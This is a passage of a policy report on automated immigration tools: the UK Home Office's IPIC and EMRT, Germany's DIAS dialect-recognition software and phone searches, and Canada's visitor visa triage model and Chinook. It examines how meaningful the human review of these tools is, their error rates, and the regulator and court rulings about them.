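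The Home Office does not tell people that IPIC has processed their records. Most public knowledge of the tool comes from documents that campaigners and lawyers obtained through freedom of information requests. Privacy International, a London campaign group, analysed them in *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint to the regulator for data protection and freedom of information (the ICO). The complaint is the fullest account of IPIC, but it gives only one side. The Home Office blacked out many passages in the documents, so some of the details below are the group's inferences.

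### How IPIC selects people

IPIC uses people's names, ages, nationalities, addresses and immigration histories, and records of detention, criminal offences, health problems, GPS tracking and "associations". It also uses information about barriers to removal, such as a pending asylum claim or a missing travel document.

Each "business rule" includes or excludes people who meet certain conditions. The Home Office told the ICO that a rule starts with the widest possible pool of records, that managers can then narrow the pool, and that the rule lists the results in order of priority. A manager sets up a working group for one type of action and assigns caseworkers to it.

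Some rules let staff filter by age or nationality. The department's equality assessment mentions using filters to find people for charter flights. Privacy International argues that nationality filters may be directly discriminatory. That objection is weaker for a charter flight, which usually takes people to their own country, than for a filter that determines whom officers consider first for detention.

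The training materials cover six sets of rules.

| Rules | What the recommendation concerns | Time to change an acceptance | Time to change a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns preparation | Steps towards removal | 5 days | 20 days |
| Reporting and offender management | Detention at a reporting centre, travel documents or voluntary departure | 5 days | 20 days |
| Digital reporting | Moving a person to digital reporting | 5 days | 20 days |
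| Tracing | Action against people who have absconded | 5 days | 20 days |
| Failed EU Settlement Scheme cases | Withheld, but probably detention or removal | Until the next weekly update | Until the next weekly update |
| Sanctions | Sharing details with other public bodies, such as the benefits department | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

### The Home Office's position

The Home Office maintains that IPIC only helps staff decide which case to work on next. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), which settled a dispute over the redactions, quotes the department's explanation. The department said that staff review every recommendation that could affect a person, that it encourages them to reject inappropriate ones, and that it sets "no targets on levels of accept and rejects". It also said that an accepted recommendation has no effect until staff enter the action in the main casework system.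 It denied using IPIC for decisions to grant bail, set bail conditions or order removal.

Privacy International accepts that this denial may be strictly true. Digital reporting, for instance, is a way of meeting a bail condition, not a condition itself. But each recommendation proposes a particular action as well as helping to put files in order. In response to an inspection that ended in January 2019, the Home Office said the tool would "push cases into the relevant reporting centre at the optimum time", and it listed detention among the actions. An officer still decides whether to detain someone who reports, but IPIC influences which people the officer considers detaining that day.

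### What the caseworker does

The steps are similar under most of the rules:

1. The caseworker opens a recommendation. Under the returns rules, a "get next" function sets the order.
2. The screen shows tabs for personal details, documents, reporting, barriers to removal, harm, family and vulnerability.
3. Most of the guides tell the caseworker to check the main casework databases as well, though not always before the first decision. They give little help with weighing what the caseworker finds there.
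4. The caseworker accepts or rejects the recommendation or, under every set of rules except sanctions, can put it on hold.
5. Accepting requires no explanation. To reject, the caseworker must choose a reason from a list, which includes "reason not listed". Under the returns rules they must also update other databases so that IPIC does not recommend the same person again.
6. The case moves to a tab of accepted or rejected recommendations, where the caseworker can change the decision for the periods in the table.
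7. If the recommendation stands, staff enter the action in the main casework system or carry it out.

The manager's guide to the sanctions rules adds an instruction to tell the team responsible for the business rules if "too many cases have been rejected". The version the Home Office released gives no number for "too many".

### Whether the design favours acceptance

In October 2024, Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* argued that the software's design pushes officials towards accepting its recommendations, because rejecting them takes more work. The group asked what would stop busy staff from approving them without proper thought.

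The Home Office requires reasons for rejecting a recommendation because, according to its training materials, they help to identify problems in the rules or the data. This explanation is reasonable, since if a rule keeps recommending people who have pending asylum claims, repeated rejections for that reason will reveal the fault. The notice about "too many" rejections may serve the same purpose, because it refers the problem to the people who can fix the rule.

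However, this system can find only the faults that caseworkers notice. A caseworker who wrongly accepts a recommendation leaves no written reason to examine, although this mistake can harm the person concerned far more than a wrongful rejection. Privacy International also cites no instruction to report "too many" acceptances. Staff may accept everything a rule produces because the rule is excellent or because they have stopped reading the files. The Home Office could require a short note for each acceptance too, listing the records the caseworker had checked.

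The reasons may also be less useful than the department hoped. Its evaluation of the pilot found that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often and recommended changing the list. A caseworker who picks that option can leave the comment box empty, in which case the rules team learns almost nothing.

Rejecting a recommendation takes longer on the screen than accepting one, but it may not be more work overall, because someone has to act on an accepted case, for example by arranging a travel document. A caseworker who wanted less work might therefore prefer to reject. This is less likely under the sanctions rules, where acceptance makes a case ready to share with another public body and may create little further work for the caseworker.

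The time limits are weaker evidence of pressure. Under four sets of rules, a caseworker has four times as long to change a rejection to an acceptance as to withdraw an acceptance. This may be because accepted cases need prompt action. Staff can also stop an action in the main casework system after the five days. But they would have to notice the mistake there, and the person concerned cannot point it out without knowing about the recommendation.

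The Home Office does not appear to have published an acceptance rate for any of the rules. The only indication is in the pilot evaluation, which found an "increased accepted rate" compared with the previous way of working. The department could easily produce the figures, because managers can run reports on everything staff have done in IPIC over the past week, month or six months.

Like override counts, an acceptance rate alone would not show whether staff were deciding correctly. The Home Office could find out more by putting dummy files with known barriers to removal into the queue and counting how many of them staff reject.

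Some evidence suggests that caseworkers reject recommendations. Duncan Lewis, a law firm, found references to IPIC in its clients' Home Office files. Privacy International describes the rejections as clear-cut cases, in which the person needed an emergency travel document or had an obvious barrier to removal, and takes them as a sign that review is superficial. The rejections show that staff catch some plain errors, but they are not evidence of how staff handle harder cases, such as a person with a serious illness but no formal barrier to removal.

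The screen makes accepting a recommendation easier to record and to leave unexplained. Nobody outside the Home Office can say whether this changes what caseworkers decide.

### Checks by managers

Only the sanctions guide describes managers sampling individual decisions. When caseworkers finish a batch, a manager looks at some of the accepted and rejected cases and can reverse either kind. The chief inspector of borders and immigration reported in 2021 that staff sampled 100 cases a month to check the rules. For each case that another department had matched to its own records, they also checked by hand whether the person's immigration status had changed.

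The Home Office had suspended these sanctions in April 2018 after the Windrush scandal, in which it had treated long-settled Commonwealth citizens as illegal immigrants. It restored them three months later with added safeguards. The sanctions appear, from the available descriptions, to have been checked more closely than recommendations about detention or removal.

Sampling can reveal a badly faulty rule, but it protects few individuals. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing no wrong decisions. If staff made 5,000 decisions that month, 50 people would be affected, and managers would on average find one of them. The manual check of matched cases protects more people because it covers every match.

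The Home Office told Privacy International in November 2023 that it checks all of IPIC's data and rules once a year, using a random sample from a feature or rule. It has not said how many errors these checks find.

### The fight over disclosure

Privacy International asked for IPIC's training materials and latest impact assessment in October 2023. The Home Office refused to release the training materials and blacked out much of the assessment, so the group complained to the ICO in May 2024. The department responded only after the ICO issued an information notice. On 1 October 2024 the Home Office released redacted training guides and a fuller version of the assessment, including the list of data that IPIC uses.

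On 11 November 2024 the ICO ruled that the Home Office could keep the remaining passages secret. It accepted that people who knew how the department ranked cases would be likely to use that knowledge to avoid enforcement. The Home Office had also compared the request to the earlier one for its sham-marriage model's criteria, where the ICO had upheld the department's decision to withhold information. Privacy International says the department has since replaced that model with another algorithm.

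The group had argued that knowing which actions IPIC recommends would not help anyone manipulate it, because they would also need to know how the rules worked and be able to change the relevant facts. This argument is persuasive for the list of actions, but less so for the filters, which could reveal a planned operation. The Home Office also feared that people would make "spurious claims" to lower their priority. Its published guidance already says that a pending asylum or human rights claim is a barrier to removal, so anyone willing to make a false claim for that purpose would have little need for the IPIC manual.

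The ICO's reasoning is also weak on profiling, which in data protection law means automatically evaluating personal characteristics. The ICO accepted the Home Office's statement that IPIC involves no profiling. According to Privacy International, however, the department accepted in its own impact assessment that IPIC does involve profiling and that the outcome could have legal or similarly significant effects. The ICO had reviewed the withheld material in full but did not explain the contradiction in its decision. Because the case concerned only access to information, the ICO did not rule on whether IPIC complied with data protection law.

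### The tool that reviewed GPS tags

The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT) recommended how the Home Office should track people on immigration bail. The law requires the department to monitor people on bail who face deportation, many of them after a criminal conviction, unless this would be impractical or breach their human rights. Staff review each person's monitoring every three months. The person may wear a GPS ankle tag or carry a handheld device that records their location continuously and requires them to scan their fingerprints several times a day.

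The Home Office began using the tool on 7 November 2022 as a stopgap until IPIC could do the same job. Caseworkers gathered much of the data by hand and entered it in a form. They recorded the tag wearer's vulnerabilities, any new convictions and missed reporting appointments, and whether the wearer had let the battery run down or tampered with the strap. If a tag had been out of contact for more than seven days without a good explanation, the tool treated its wearer as non-compliant.

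The tool also generated a harm score, which ran from below 150 to 600 and placed each person in one of five tiers. The score related mainly to the offence. The bail policy classed illegal entry as low harm, theft as medium and false imprisonment as very high, but it did not explain how the tool calculated the score. Each tier had a minimum period on each device, though the policy described these periods as indicative. A score of at least 400, in the second-highest tier, might correspond to a six-year sentence and mean 12 months on an ankle tag and 30 months on a handheld device.

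The tool could recommend only moving a person from an ankle tag to a handheld device (green) or keeping the ankle tag (red). It could not recommend ending GPS tracking, even for someone who was seriously ill. The training materials told caseworkers to consider whether monitoring was still necessary, but the standard forms had no wording for ending it.

Caseworkers could reject a recommendation, but Privacy International found nothing that allowed them to correct a harm score they thought too high, and they were instructed not to move anyone to a handheld device before the minimum period had passed. The group argues that the score may therefore count as a solely automated decision, even though an official signed the review. An authorising officer also had to approve each move to a handheld device, just as a second official had to approve the more lenient decision on red visa applications at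 Croydon. For decisions to keep someone on an ankle tag, the materials mention only feedback, not approval.

Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, when the Home Office says it was using the tool in every case, staff carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews and ended monitoring in 0.9% of them, or about 16. The law required monitoring in most of these cases, and a different team reviewed direct requests to end it, so the tool may not have caused the low rate. A comparison with reviews before November 2022 would be more informative, but Privacy International does not report one.

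### Whether the Home Office still used it

Official statements about the tool's later use conflict.

| Date | What the Home Office stated |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | No decision support tool was in use, and staff carried out reviews manually |
| May 2024 | A letter about one man's case said that staff had entered his details into a "support tool" at a scheduled review |
| September 2024 | It had stopped using the EMRT in August 2023, because there was too little evidence that it made the work more efficient |
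| January 2025 | The bail policy said that decision-makers "may have access to" a decision support tool |

Privacy International believes the May 2024 letter contradicts the claim that the tool was no longer in use. It may be right, but the released copy conceals the date of the review, which may have taken place before August 2023. The 2025 policy may also contain old wording that nobody removed. The evidence does not establish that the Home Office used the tool after August 2023, but it does show that a person on a tag could not reliably find out from official documents whether software had influenced their review.

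While the tool was in use, the Home Office told tag wearers in a notice that the final decision of any review involved no automated decision-making. Privacy International says the department never wrote a separate impact assessment for the EMRT and, when asked for one, pointed to the assessment for IPIC.

### The ruling on the GPS pilot

The ICO's one binding ruling on GPS tagging concerned a different group, people who had arrived in Britain without authorisation and were on immigration bail. The Home Office could tag up to 600 of them in a pilot that began in 2022. Privacy International complained in August 2022. On 6 July 2023 the ICO sent the Home Office a report on breaches of data protection law in the pilot, according to the ICO's freedom of information disclosure *IC-498590-S7F0* (2026).

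Almost eight months later, the regulator issued an enforcement notice, which it announced in March 2024. The ICO (2024) said the Home Office had not properly assessed how far constant tracking intruded on people's privacy and had not told them clearly what data it was collecting and why. EIN reported that the regulator also formally warned the department that it would break the law and face enforcement action if it processed data on the same basis again.

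The Home Office has since stopped tagging people for arriving by small boat or another irregular route. That tagging was a temporary pilot, so the notice may not be why it ended. According to Privacy International's *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice on GPS Tagging*, the department can still access the location data it collected, apparently without adequate protection. The group also argues that new tagging policies ignore some of the ICO's suggested corrections, and that an immigration act adopted in December 2025 will make electronic monitoring more common.

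### The 2025 complaint

Privacy International filed its complaint about IPIC and the EMRT on 18 August 2025, applying much of the ICO's criticism of the GPS pilot to the two tools. *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* summarises the main claims, which are that the Home Office has no clear legal basis for the processing, does not tell people about it and has not properly assessed the risks. Computer Weekly reported that the complaint could lead to a ban on unlawful use of the tools.

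Privacy International says that caseworkers' review of IPIC's recommendations is too superficial to count as meaningful human involvement. This claim is especially important because the Home Office relies so heavily on human review in its impact assessment. In the parts it released, the safeguards against wrong recommendations are testing and the caseworker's power to reject them. The assessment does not cover whether caseworkers have enough guidance to use that power well. Without published acceptance rates and error figures, Privacy International's claim is hard to prove, but the Home Office also has no public evidence that its main safeguard works.

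The ICO does not appear to have announced a decision on the complaint by December 2026, more than 15 months after receiving it. This delay is not yet unusual, since the ICO took about 18 months to act on the GPS complaint. In June, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that critics had threatened the ICO with legal action, accusing it of ignoring thousands of complaints.

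*Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group published in late October, describes a system that still includes IPIC. Chiusi calls the tool opaque and found that officials still routinely refuse or redact answers to freedom of information requests about immigration technology.

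## Automated dialect recognition in German asylum cases, 2017 to 2026

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF), which decides asylum claims, has used software since 2017 to estimate which dialect an applicant speaks. The software is called DIAS, from the German for "dialect identification assistant". Like Sprakab's reports, its estimate is used to test an applicant's stated origin, but officials get it before interviewing the applicant. According to Juliane Beck's article *Where Are You Really From?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Germany was still the only country actively using such software in June 2026.

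### Why the BAMF adopted it

In 2025, 65.4% of adults making a first asylum application in Germany had no passport, passport substitute or identity card. The figure comes from *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2025* (2026), one of several answers the federal government (Bundesregierung) has given to questions from the Left party in parliament.

The BAMF confirmed in March 2017 that it would test dialect software. *Germany to test dialect analysis software on asylum-seekers* (2017), a news report from that month, describes official concern that some applicants from Arab countries were falsely claiming to be Syrian. Manzotti, in *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers’ country of origin*, also points to the scandal over Franco A., a German far-right extremist who pretended to be Syrian and received protection. The scandal broke only in late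 April 2017, so it cannot have prompted the original plan, but it probably made wider use of the software easier to justify. By 2018 the software was standard in every BAMF branch office.

The BAMF's reputation had also suffered. In 2017 applicants challenged 73.4% of its refusals in court and won 22% of the cases. Stephan Scheel, a sociologist interviewed in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025), thinks the agency hoped technology would make its decisions look better.

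### From a telephone call to a percentage

The BAMF uses DIAS on applicants over 14 whose identity documents are missing, look forged or may have been obtained illegally. It usually does this when they apply. As the BAMF's *Tutorial DIAS 3.1* (2022) instructs, a member of staff enters the applicant's file number and dials an internal telephone number. The applicant then describes a picture over the phone in their mother tongue for two to three minutes. If the recording is poor, staff may make another.

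The software analyses the sound of the recording, counts how often particular speech sounds (phonemes) occur and examines sentence structure. For the sound, it uses a technique called i-vectors. In its standard form, this technique represents a recording as

*M* = *m* + *Tw*

Here *M* is a long list of numbers describing the recording's sound, and *m* is the average of such lists over many speakers. *T* is a matrix that the software learned from training recordings, and *w*, the i-vector, is a much shorter list that describes how this recording differs from the average. The software can compare *w* with the patterns it learned for each dialect. But *w* also reflects the speaker's own voice and the quality of the telephone line, so the software needs varied training recordings to separate these effects from those of dialect.

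The resulting report gives percentages, such as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi, which describe how well the recording fits the stored models. To infer the applicant's country, an official has to consider where people speak each dialect. People speak Levantine Arabic in Syria, Lebanon and Jordan, for example, so a Jordanian who claims to be Syrian may well receive a report that supports the claim.

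DIAS covers five broad groups of Arabic dialects: Maghrebi, Levantine, Egyptian, Iraqi and Gulf. In July 2022 the BAMF added Persian (Farsi), Dari and Pashto, but it dropped Pashto in April 2023. The reason is not clear from the published test results, in which Pashto had a higher recognition rate (77.7%) than Dari and Persian (73.07%), which remain in use.

The software also contains models of 19 other languages, which help it recognise when someone is speaking none of the languages it covers. This may be why Nicolas Chevreux, an asylum adviser with mostly Afghan clients, has seen Vietnamese appear in some reports. He told Mrkaja that the technology makes gross errors. A small percentage for Vietnamese would matter little, but a large one would mean that the software had failed on that recording.

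### What the official figures measure

The German federal government gave most of the available statistics in two parliamentary answers, *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (August 2022) and *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (November 2023).

| Period | Uses | Recognition rate for Arabic | Reports not supporting the applicant |
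|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,923 | About 80% | 21% |
| 2021 | 15,052 | About 85% after retraining | 22% |
| 2022 | 29,632 | About 85% | 22% |
| January to June 2023 | 22,947 | About 87% after retraining | 19% |

Use of DIAS nearly tripled between the first and second halves of 2022, probably in large part because the software could now handle the main languages of Afghanistan and Iran. The BAMF spent about €831,000 on it in 2021, or €55 per use, a fraction of what the Home Office paid for a human analyst's report.

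Later figures for the recognition rate are 86% in June 2024 and "up to 85%" in June 2026. Without the test data, nobody outside the BAMF can tell whether the software has become slightly worse. The government says it measures the rate in "overall tests" of the Arabic dialects, but it does not state in its answers how many recordings the tests contain, who the speakers are or how each dialect scored.

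In July 2022, BAMF (2022) told a freedom of information requester that most of the training data came from linguistic institutions. A month later the Bundesregierung named the main supplier, the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, and gave the number of recordings for each dialect. The Levantine model had 6,680, about half of the Arabic total, and the Iraqi model only 1,158. If the test recordings have a similar mix, the average could hide large differences between dialects. A rate of 95% for Levantine and 75% for the other dialects would give 85% overall.

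Members of parliament also asked for the software's error rate. The government replied that no such rate existed, because a result is only an indication of origin. But if the software recognises 85% of test recordings correctly, it fails on the other 15%, regardless of how officials use the results.

The share of reports that did not support the applicant also differed widely by nationality. In the first half of 2022 it was 3% for Moroccans, 29% for Syrians, 71% for Sudanese and 72% for Yemenis. The Yemeni figure had been 9% in 2021. A change in the software is a more plausible explanation for this rise than a sudden increase in lying by Yemenis, because DIAS has no separate model for Yemeni or Sudanese Arabic. Chance may also have played a part, since the percentages could come from groups as small as 18 Yemenis and 17 Sudanese.

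The BAMF seems to have recorded few of these results. In 2021 it used the software roughly 100 times on stateless people, but the government had fewer than ten results for them. Staff enter the results by hand, and the government warns that the results have limited reliability.

### The linguists' objections

Mark Liberman, who directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, doubts that software can make the distinctions the BAMF wants. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software*, he says there is no well-defined difference between a language and a dialect. He thinks that drawing sharp lines between spoken Iranian Persian, Dari and Pashto is "probably pretty much hopeless", though he says he is no expert on these languages. His objection is strongest for Dari and Iranian Persian, because they are varieties of one language, while Pashto is a separate language.

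Dialects can also span national borders. A BAMF official told Scheel that the local dialect in Daraa, a Syrian city near Jordan, makes it impossible to check whether someone comes from the Syrian side. People also mix languages, and the speech of an applicant who has lived in several countries may reflect those countries more than the place of birth. Human analysts face this problem too.

These errors would repeatedly affect the same kinds of people, so an average recognition rate understates the risk to them. A second recording would probably not help, because it would contain the same mixture of features.

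The BAMF replies that the result is one indication among several. The federal government says the result can "neither confirm nor refute" an applicant's account and does not count as evidence. Whether this answers the linguists' criticism depends on how much an official should infer from a report that contradicts the applicant.

### How many contradicted applicants told the truth

Suppose that DIAS assesses 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 have given their true origin, and that it is right about 85% of each group.

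| Applicants | Report supports the claim | Report contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 900 truthful | 765 | 135 |
| 100 untruthful | 15 | 85 |
| Total | 780 | 220 |

Of the 220 people whose claims the software contradicts, 135 (about 61%) told the truth. These false positives outnumber the 85 people it correctly flags because there were nine times as many truthful applicants as untruthful ones.

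A contradiction still raises the chance that a claim is false from 10% to 39%. That justifies further questions but is a weak reason to disbelieve someone. A supportive report is much more dependable, because 98% of the people who receive one are truthful. On these figures, DIAS could be most useful to honest applicants who have no papers.

The example makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Nobody knows the true share of false claims. If it were 30%, the software would contradict 105 truthful applicants and 255 untruthful ones, and only 29% of those contradicted would be telling the truth.
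- The official rate measures how often the software names the right dialect, which differs from how often it detects a false claim. A wrong label can still contradict a liar's story, so DIAS might catch more than 85 of the 100.
- Every untruthful applicant in the example claims a country with a different dialect. The software would miss many who do not, such as the Jordanian posing as a Syrian.
- The software is equally accurate for all dialects, and performs as well on real applicants as on the test recordings.

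The 220 contradictions amount to 22% of applicants, which matches the official figure for 2021 and 2022, but very different assumptions produce the same total. If everyone told the truth and DIAS wrongly contradicted 22% of them, all of those contradicted would be truthful. If about 21% of applicants lied, and DIAS caught 85% of them while wrongly contradicting 5% of the others, about 18% of those contradicted would be truthful.

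The BAMF could narrow this range by comparing DIAS reports with the nationality in genuine passports that some applicants submit after their speech has been analysed. These applicants may not be typical of everyone without papers, but the comparison would be a better test than counting how often reports and claims agree.

### In the interview and the written decision

Staff place the report in the applicant's file, and the interviewing official uses it to prepare questions about origin. If the report contradicts the applicant's account, the official must raise this and give the applicant a chance to respond. If serious doubts remain, the BAMF can in exceptional cases commission a report from an outside linguist, based on a new and longer recording. The government does not count how often this happens. When members of parliament asked whether applicants could demand a second test or a linguist's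 report, the government described only the BAMF's power to order one.

This procedure gives the official a long conversation with the applicant, which many reviewers of such tools lack. But the software's result comes before that conversation, which weakens the advantage. Manzotti objects that the result shapes the interview before the applicant has explained their background, and finds it hard to believe that it does not prejudice the interviewer. Closer questioning can also turn up more inconsistencies, as with the red grade on British visa applications.

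Manzotti also sees a double standard. Under its instructions, the BAMF uses DIAS when an applicant's nationality is not beyond doubt, a higher standard of proof than refugee law generally requires. Yet for its own evidence it relies on software with a substantial error rate.

The result is difficult to trace from the interview to the written decision. According to Verfassungsblog, the BAMF cannot say precisely how much weight the report carries in the decision. AlgorithmWatch reports that DIAS has strongly influenced some people's cases but describes none of them. A refusal might also rely on vague answers to questions that the report prompted, without mentioning the software.

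Beck wrote in June 2026 that no court cases on DIAS were pending. Judges may still see its reports, because the reports stay in applicants' files, and applicants brought more than 156,000 asylum suits between January and November 2025. But a judge who believes an applicant's account of their origin can overturn a refusal without deciding whether the software is reliable.

### Training, evaluation and interest abroad

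BAMF documents obtained by the transparency site FragDenStaat contain no rules for interpreting the percentages. Derya Özkul, a researcher who has studied the training materials, told Mrkaja that they do not explain the technology's limits. Beck found much the same in 2026, and also that staff receive no specific training on automation bias or selective adherence. Yet the government said in 2023 that officials using another BAMF tool, which searches interview transcripts for security concerns, were trained on automation bias. The agency therefore knew about the problem and had a course it could have adapted.

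DIAS went years without an outside evaluation. In August 2022 the government was still preparing to involve a German university, and Tobias Bocklet of the Nuremberg Institute of Technology began work on the project in late 2023. At a BAMF event in June 2024, he reported that DIAS identified 86% of dialects correctly, compared with almost 77% for human experts.

This is the strongest published evidence for the software, but it is hard to assess without knowing who the experts were and what they heard. If they had only DIAS's short recordings, they heard far less speech than Sprakab's analysts usually did. Bocklet's institute carried out its evaluation in 2024, but by June 2026 it had not published the promised white paper, which had no publication date.

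Other governments became interested before any independent results were available. According to the German government, Austria, Finland, Greece, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland took part in discussions about cooperating on language analysis. The BAMF demonstrated DIAS in Norway and Switzerland but did not let other countries use it.

In its 2023 digital strategy, the European Union's asylum agency proposed a common language detection tool, to be developed over ten years, with a pool of human analysts for further checks. Manzotti expects the agency to base the tool on DIAS and fears that border officials will use it during screening, which lasts no more than seven days. A mistaken result could then send an applicant into a faster procedure with fewer safeguards, before anyone has heard their claim in full.

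### The ruling on asylum seekers' phones

In 2017 the BAMF also began copying data from the phones of applicants without valid passports. Software turns the data into a report on where the phone has been, which countries its owner has called and which languages appear in the messages. By January 2025 the programme had cost €22 million. In the first half of 2023, 73% of these analyses produced nothing usable. According to figures from 2022, the software disproved the applicant's stated identity in about 3% of cases.

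Three people challenged the BAMF's reading of phones in court with help from a civil liberties organisation. In June 2021 the Berlin Administrative Court ruled that an order to unlock a phone was disproportionate. The Federal Administrative Court upheld that result on 16 February 2023, holding that the BAMF could not lawfully read phones routinely without first considering less intrusive ways to establish identity.

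The BAMF then required one of its lawyers to approve each demand for access to a phone. The lawyer had to consider whether other documents, such as an identity card, driving licence or expired passport, would be enough. But the agency did not treat the asylum interview as a less intrusive alternative, and continued to read phones before the interview. It produced 9,625 phone reports in the first half of 2023, compared with 6,486 in the whole of 2022.

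Critics accused the BAMF of copying data in case it later became useful. The federal data protection commissioner's office told Mrkaja that doing so in every case, without checking whether it was proportionate, was unlawful. In June 2025 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), the organisation behind the lawsuits, supported a formal reprimand that the commissioner was considering over one such case.

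The BAMF has since read far fewer devices. In 2025 it read 576, fewer than one for every 100 adults who applied without papers, and the Bundesregierung says that officials now decide on each reading individually. The ruling probably contributed to the decline, but the delay suggests that it was not enough by itself. The poor results and continued pressure from the commissioner may also have contributed.

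### Why nobody was challenging the dialect software

The phone claimants could object to the search itself because it invaded their privacy, whether or not the data affected a decision on their asylum claims. Describing a picture for two minutes reveals much less. The main danger of DIAS is a wrong result, and an applicant who complains of one has to show that it contributed to the refusal. That is harder to prove because the BAMF maintains that the result is only an indication.

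The law also gives the BAMF more support, because the Asylum Act expressly allows it to record speech to determine where someone comes from, provided it informs them beforehand. Phone searches were successfully challenged on the ground that officials should first try something less intrusive, but that argument would be difficult to use against such a short recording.

DIAS's failures are less visible than the phone software's because it always produces percentages. Its official recognition rate of about 85% may also sound reassuring to a judge. To challenge DIAS properly, a lawyer would need test results for the client's dialect and an estimate of how often the software contradicts truthful people, but the BAMF has published neither.

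An asylum lawyer's first duty is to win protection for the client. If a birth certificate or a relative's testimony can establish where the client comes from, the lawyer has little reason to spend time challenging the software.

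## Canadian visa triage and the Federal Court, 2018 to 2026

Refused applicants in Canada, unlike those in Germany, have repeatedly challenged the use of software in court. Most of these cases concern Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that shows visa officers many applications at once and supplies standard wording for refusals. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) also uses a statistical model that sorts visitor visa applications and approves part of the simplest ones. People often confuse the model with Chinook, and at least one judge seems to have done so.

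### The model that sorts visitor visa applications

IRCC introduced the model in 2018 for applications from China and India, because it received so many from those countries. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note*, a 2025 briefing for the minister, the department updated both versions in January 2022 and added a third for all other countries. Some of the sorting rules come from officers and others from computer analysis of data.

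To get a visa, a visitor must be eligible and admissible. Eligibility includes being likely to leave Canada on time, while admissibility depends on security and criminal record checks. Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a lawyer's account of the system, describes three tiers of risk. In the lowest tier, the model approves eligibility, then an officer checks admissibility and makes the final decision. In the other two, officers assess both themselves. The immigration department, IRCC, told a parliamentary committee in *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) that the model made eligibility assessments 87% faster for simple files, and that the system never refuses an application or recommends a refusal.

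However, officers can learn something from the model not approving a file. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 applicants are eligible and the model approves 500 of them, all correctly. Officers then decide the other 500, of whom 300 are eligible. The share of ineligible applicants has risen from 20% to 40%, so an officer who knows how the sorting works has reason to be more suspicious of every file they receive. Hiding the tiers would not remove this effect, because officers only decide eligibility for files the model has not approved. It would still stop them from learning whether a file was medium or high risk, which the lawyer who described the tiers suspects could sway a decision.

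### What officers see in Chinook

A team of immigration officers and technical staff wrote the first version of Chinook in Microsoft Excel, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. The Federal Court described how the tool works in *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), based on sworn evidence from both sides. The tool's Module 3 takes details such as age and marital status from the department's main case system and arranges them in columns. Officers can open the applicant's documents while they use it. They record their decisions in Module 4, which offers ready-made reasons for refusal that they can adapt to the applicant.

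The spreadsheet can also hold an officer's temporary working notes and "risk indicators", which warn of trends that worry the department. Some of these indicators come from a separate program, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool. William Tao, an immigration lawyer who researches these systems, told the court that the program looks for patterns linked to past bad outcomes, such as officers' findings that earlier applicants had lied. If those findings were wrong, the patterns could repeat the error, as British sorting by nationality could. The judge accepted the concern as legitimate in general, but noted evidence of a "firewall" and a bias check between the patterns and the warnings officers see.

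IRCC says Chinook contains no artificial intelligence or decision-making algorithm and runs independently of the sorting model. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022) reports an efficiency gain of 18% to 30%, partly because officers spent less time waiting for a slow computer system. Stock wording probably also makes refusals easier, since officers must give reasons for refusing an application but not for approving one.

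### The Directive on Automated Decision-Making

The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees government administration, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. Before a department starts using a system that the Directive covers, it must complete an impact assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels, from level I for decisions with little effect on people to level IV for those with very serious and lasting effects. From level II upwards, the department must have an expert review the system ("peer review" in the Directive) and tell applicants in plain language that it is using automation. Software may make the final decision at levels I and II, but a human must make it at levels III and IV.

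IRCC rated the visitor visa model's impact as moderate (level II). At that level, the Directive does not require an officer to make the final decision, so IRCC could remove that step without breaching it. The department already lets rules-based software give final approval to some electronic travel authorisations, and it did the same in a temporary scheme for Ukrainians.

The peer review also predated much of what IRCC went on to use. The National Research Council, a government research body, carried it out in 2018, before the Directive existed. According to the page that presents IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) for the visitor visa model, the review does not cover everything in the Directive. The reviewers also could not have examined the version for the rest of the world, which IRCC added four years later, and a model that works well for Chinese tourists may work badly for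 Nigerian ones.

IRCC lists several safeguards for the visitor visa model, including a review for discriminatory effects and officers' power to overturn an eligibility approval. That power does not help applicants whom the model wrongly leaves in a slower tier.

IRCC (2023) gives more detail on the danger that officers will defer to the sorting, though it assesses a different group of tools, which use only rules that staff wrote. Officers are trained not to let the sorting influence them, and the user manual describes the groups as administrative and no guide to risk. The deciding officers can presumably see the labels, since these precautions would make little sense otherwise. Hiding the labels would be a stronger safeguard because they could not then influence officers.

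The department also monitors whether officers would approve eligibility in the cases these tools approve. High agreement would show that the tools rarely approve someone an officer would refuse, but not how many equally eligible people ended up in the slower groups.

Some tools do not need an assessment. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists the status of each one.

| Tool | What it does | Impact assessment |
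|---|---|---|
| Overseas visitor visa model | Sorts files and approves eligibility in routine cases | Completed |
| Study permit sorting | Assigns files to officers | Not required, because it does not make or recommend a decision |
| Electronic travel authorisation | Gives some applications final approval | Not required, because it predates the rule |
| Spreadsheet of application details, apparently Chinook | Displays information to officers | In progress |

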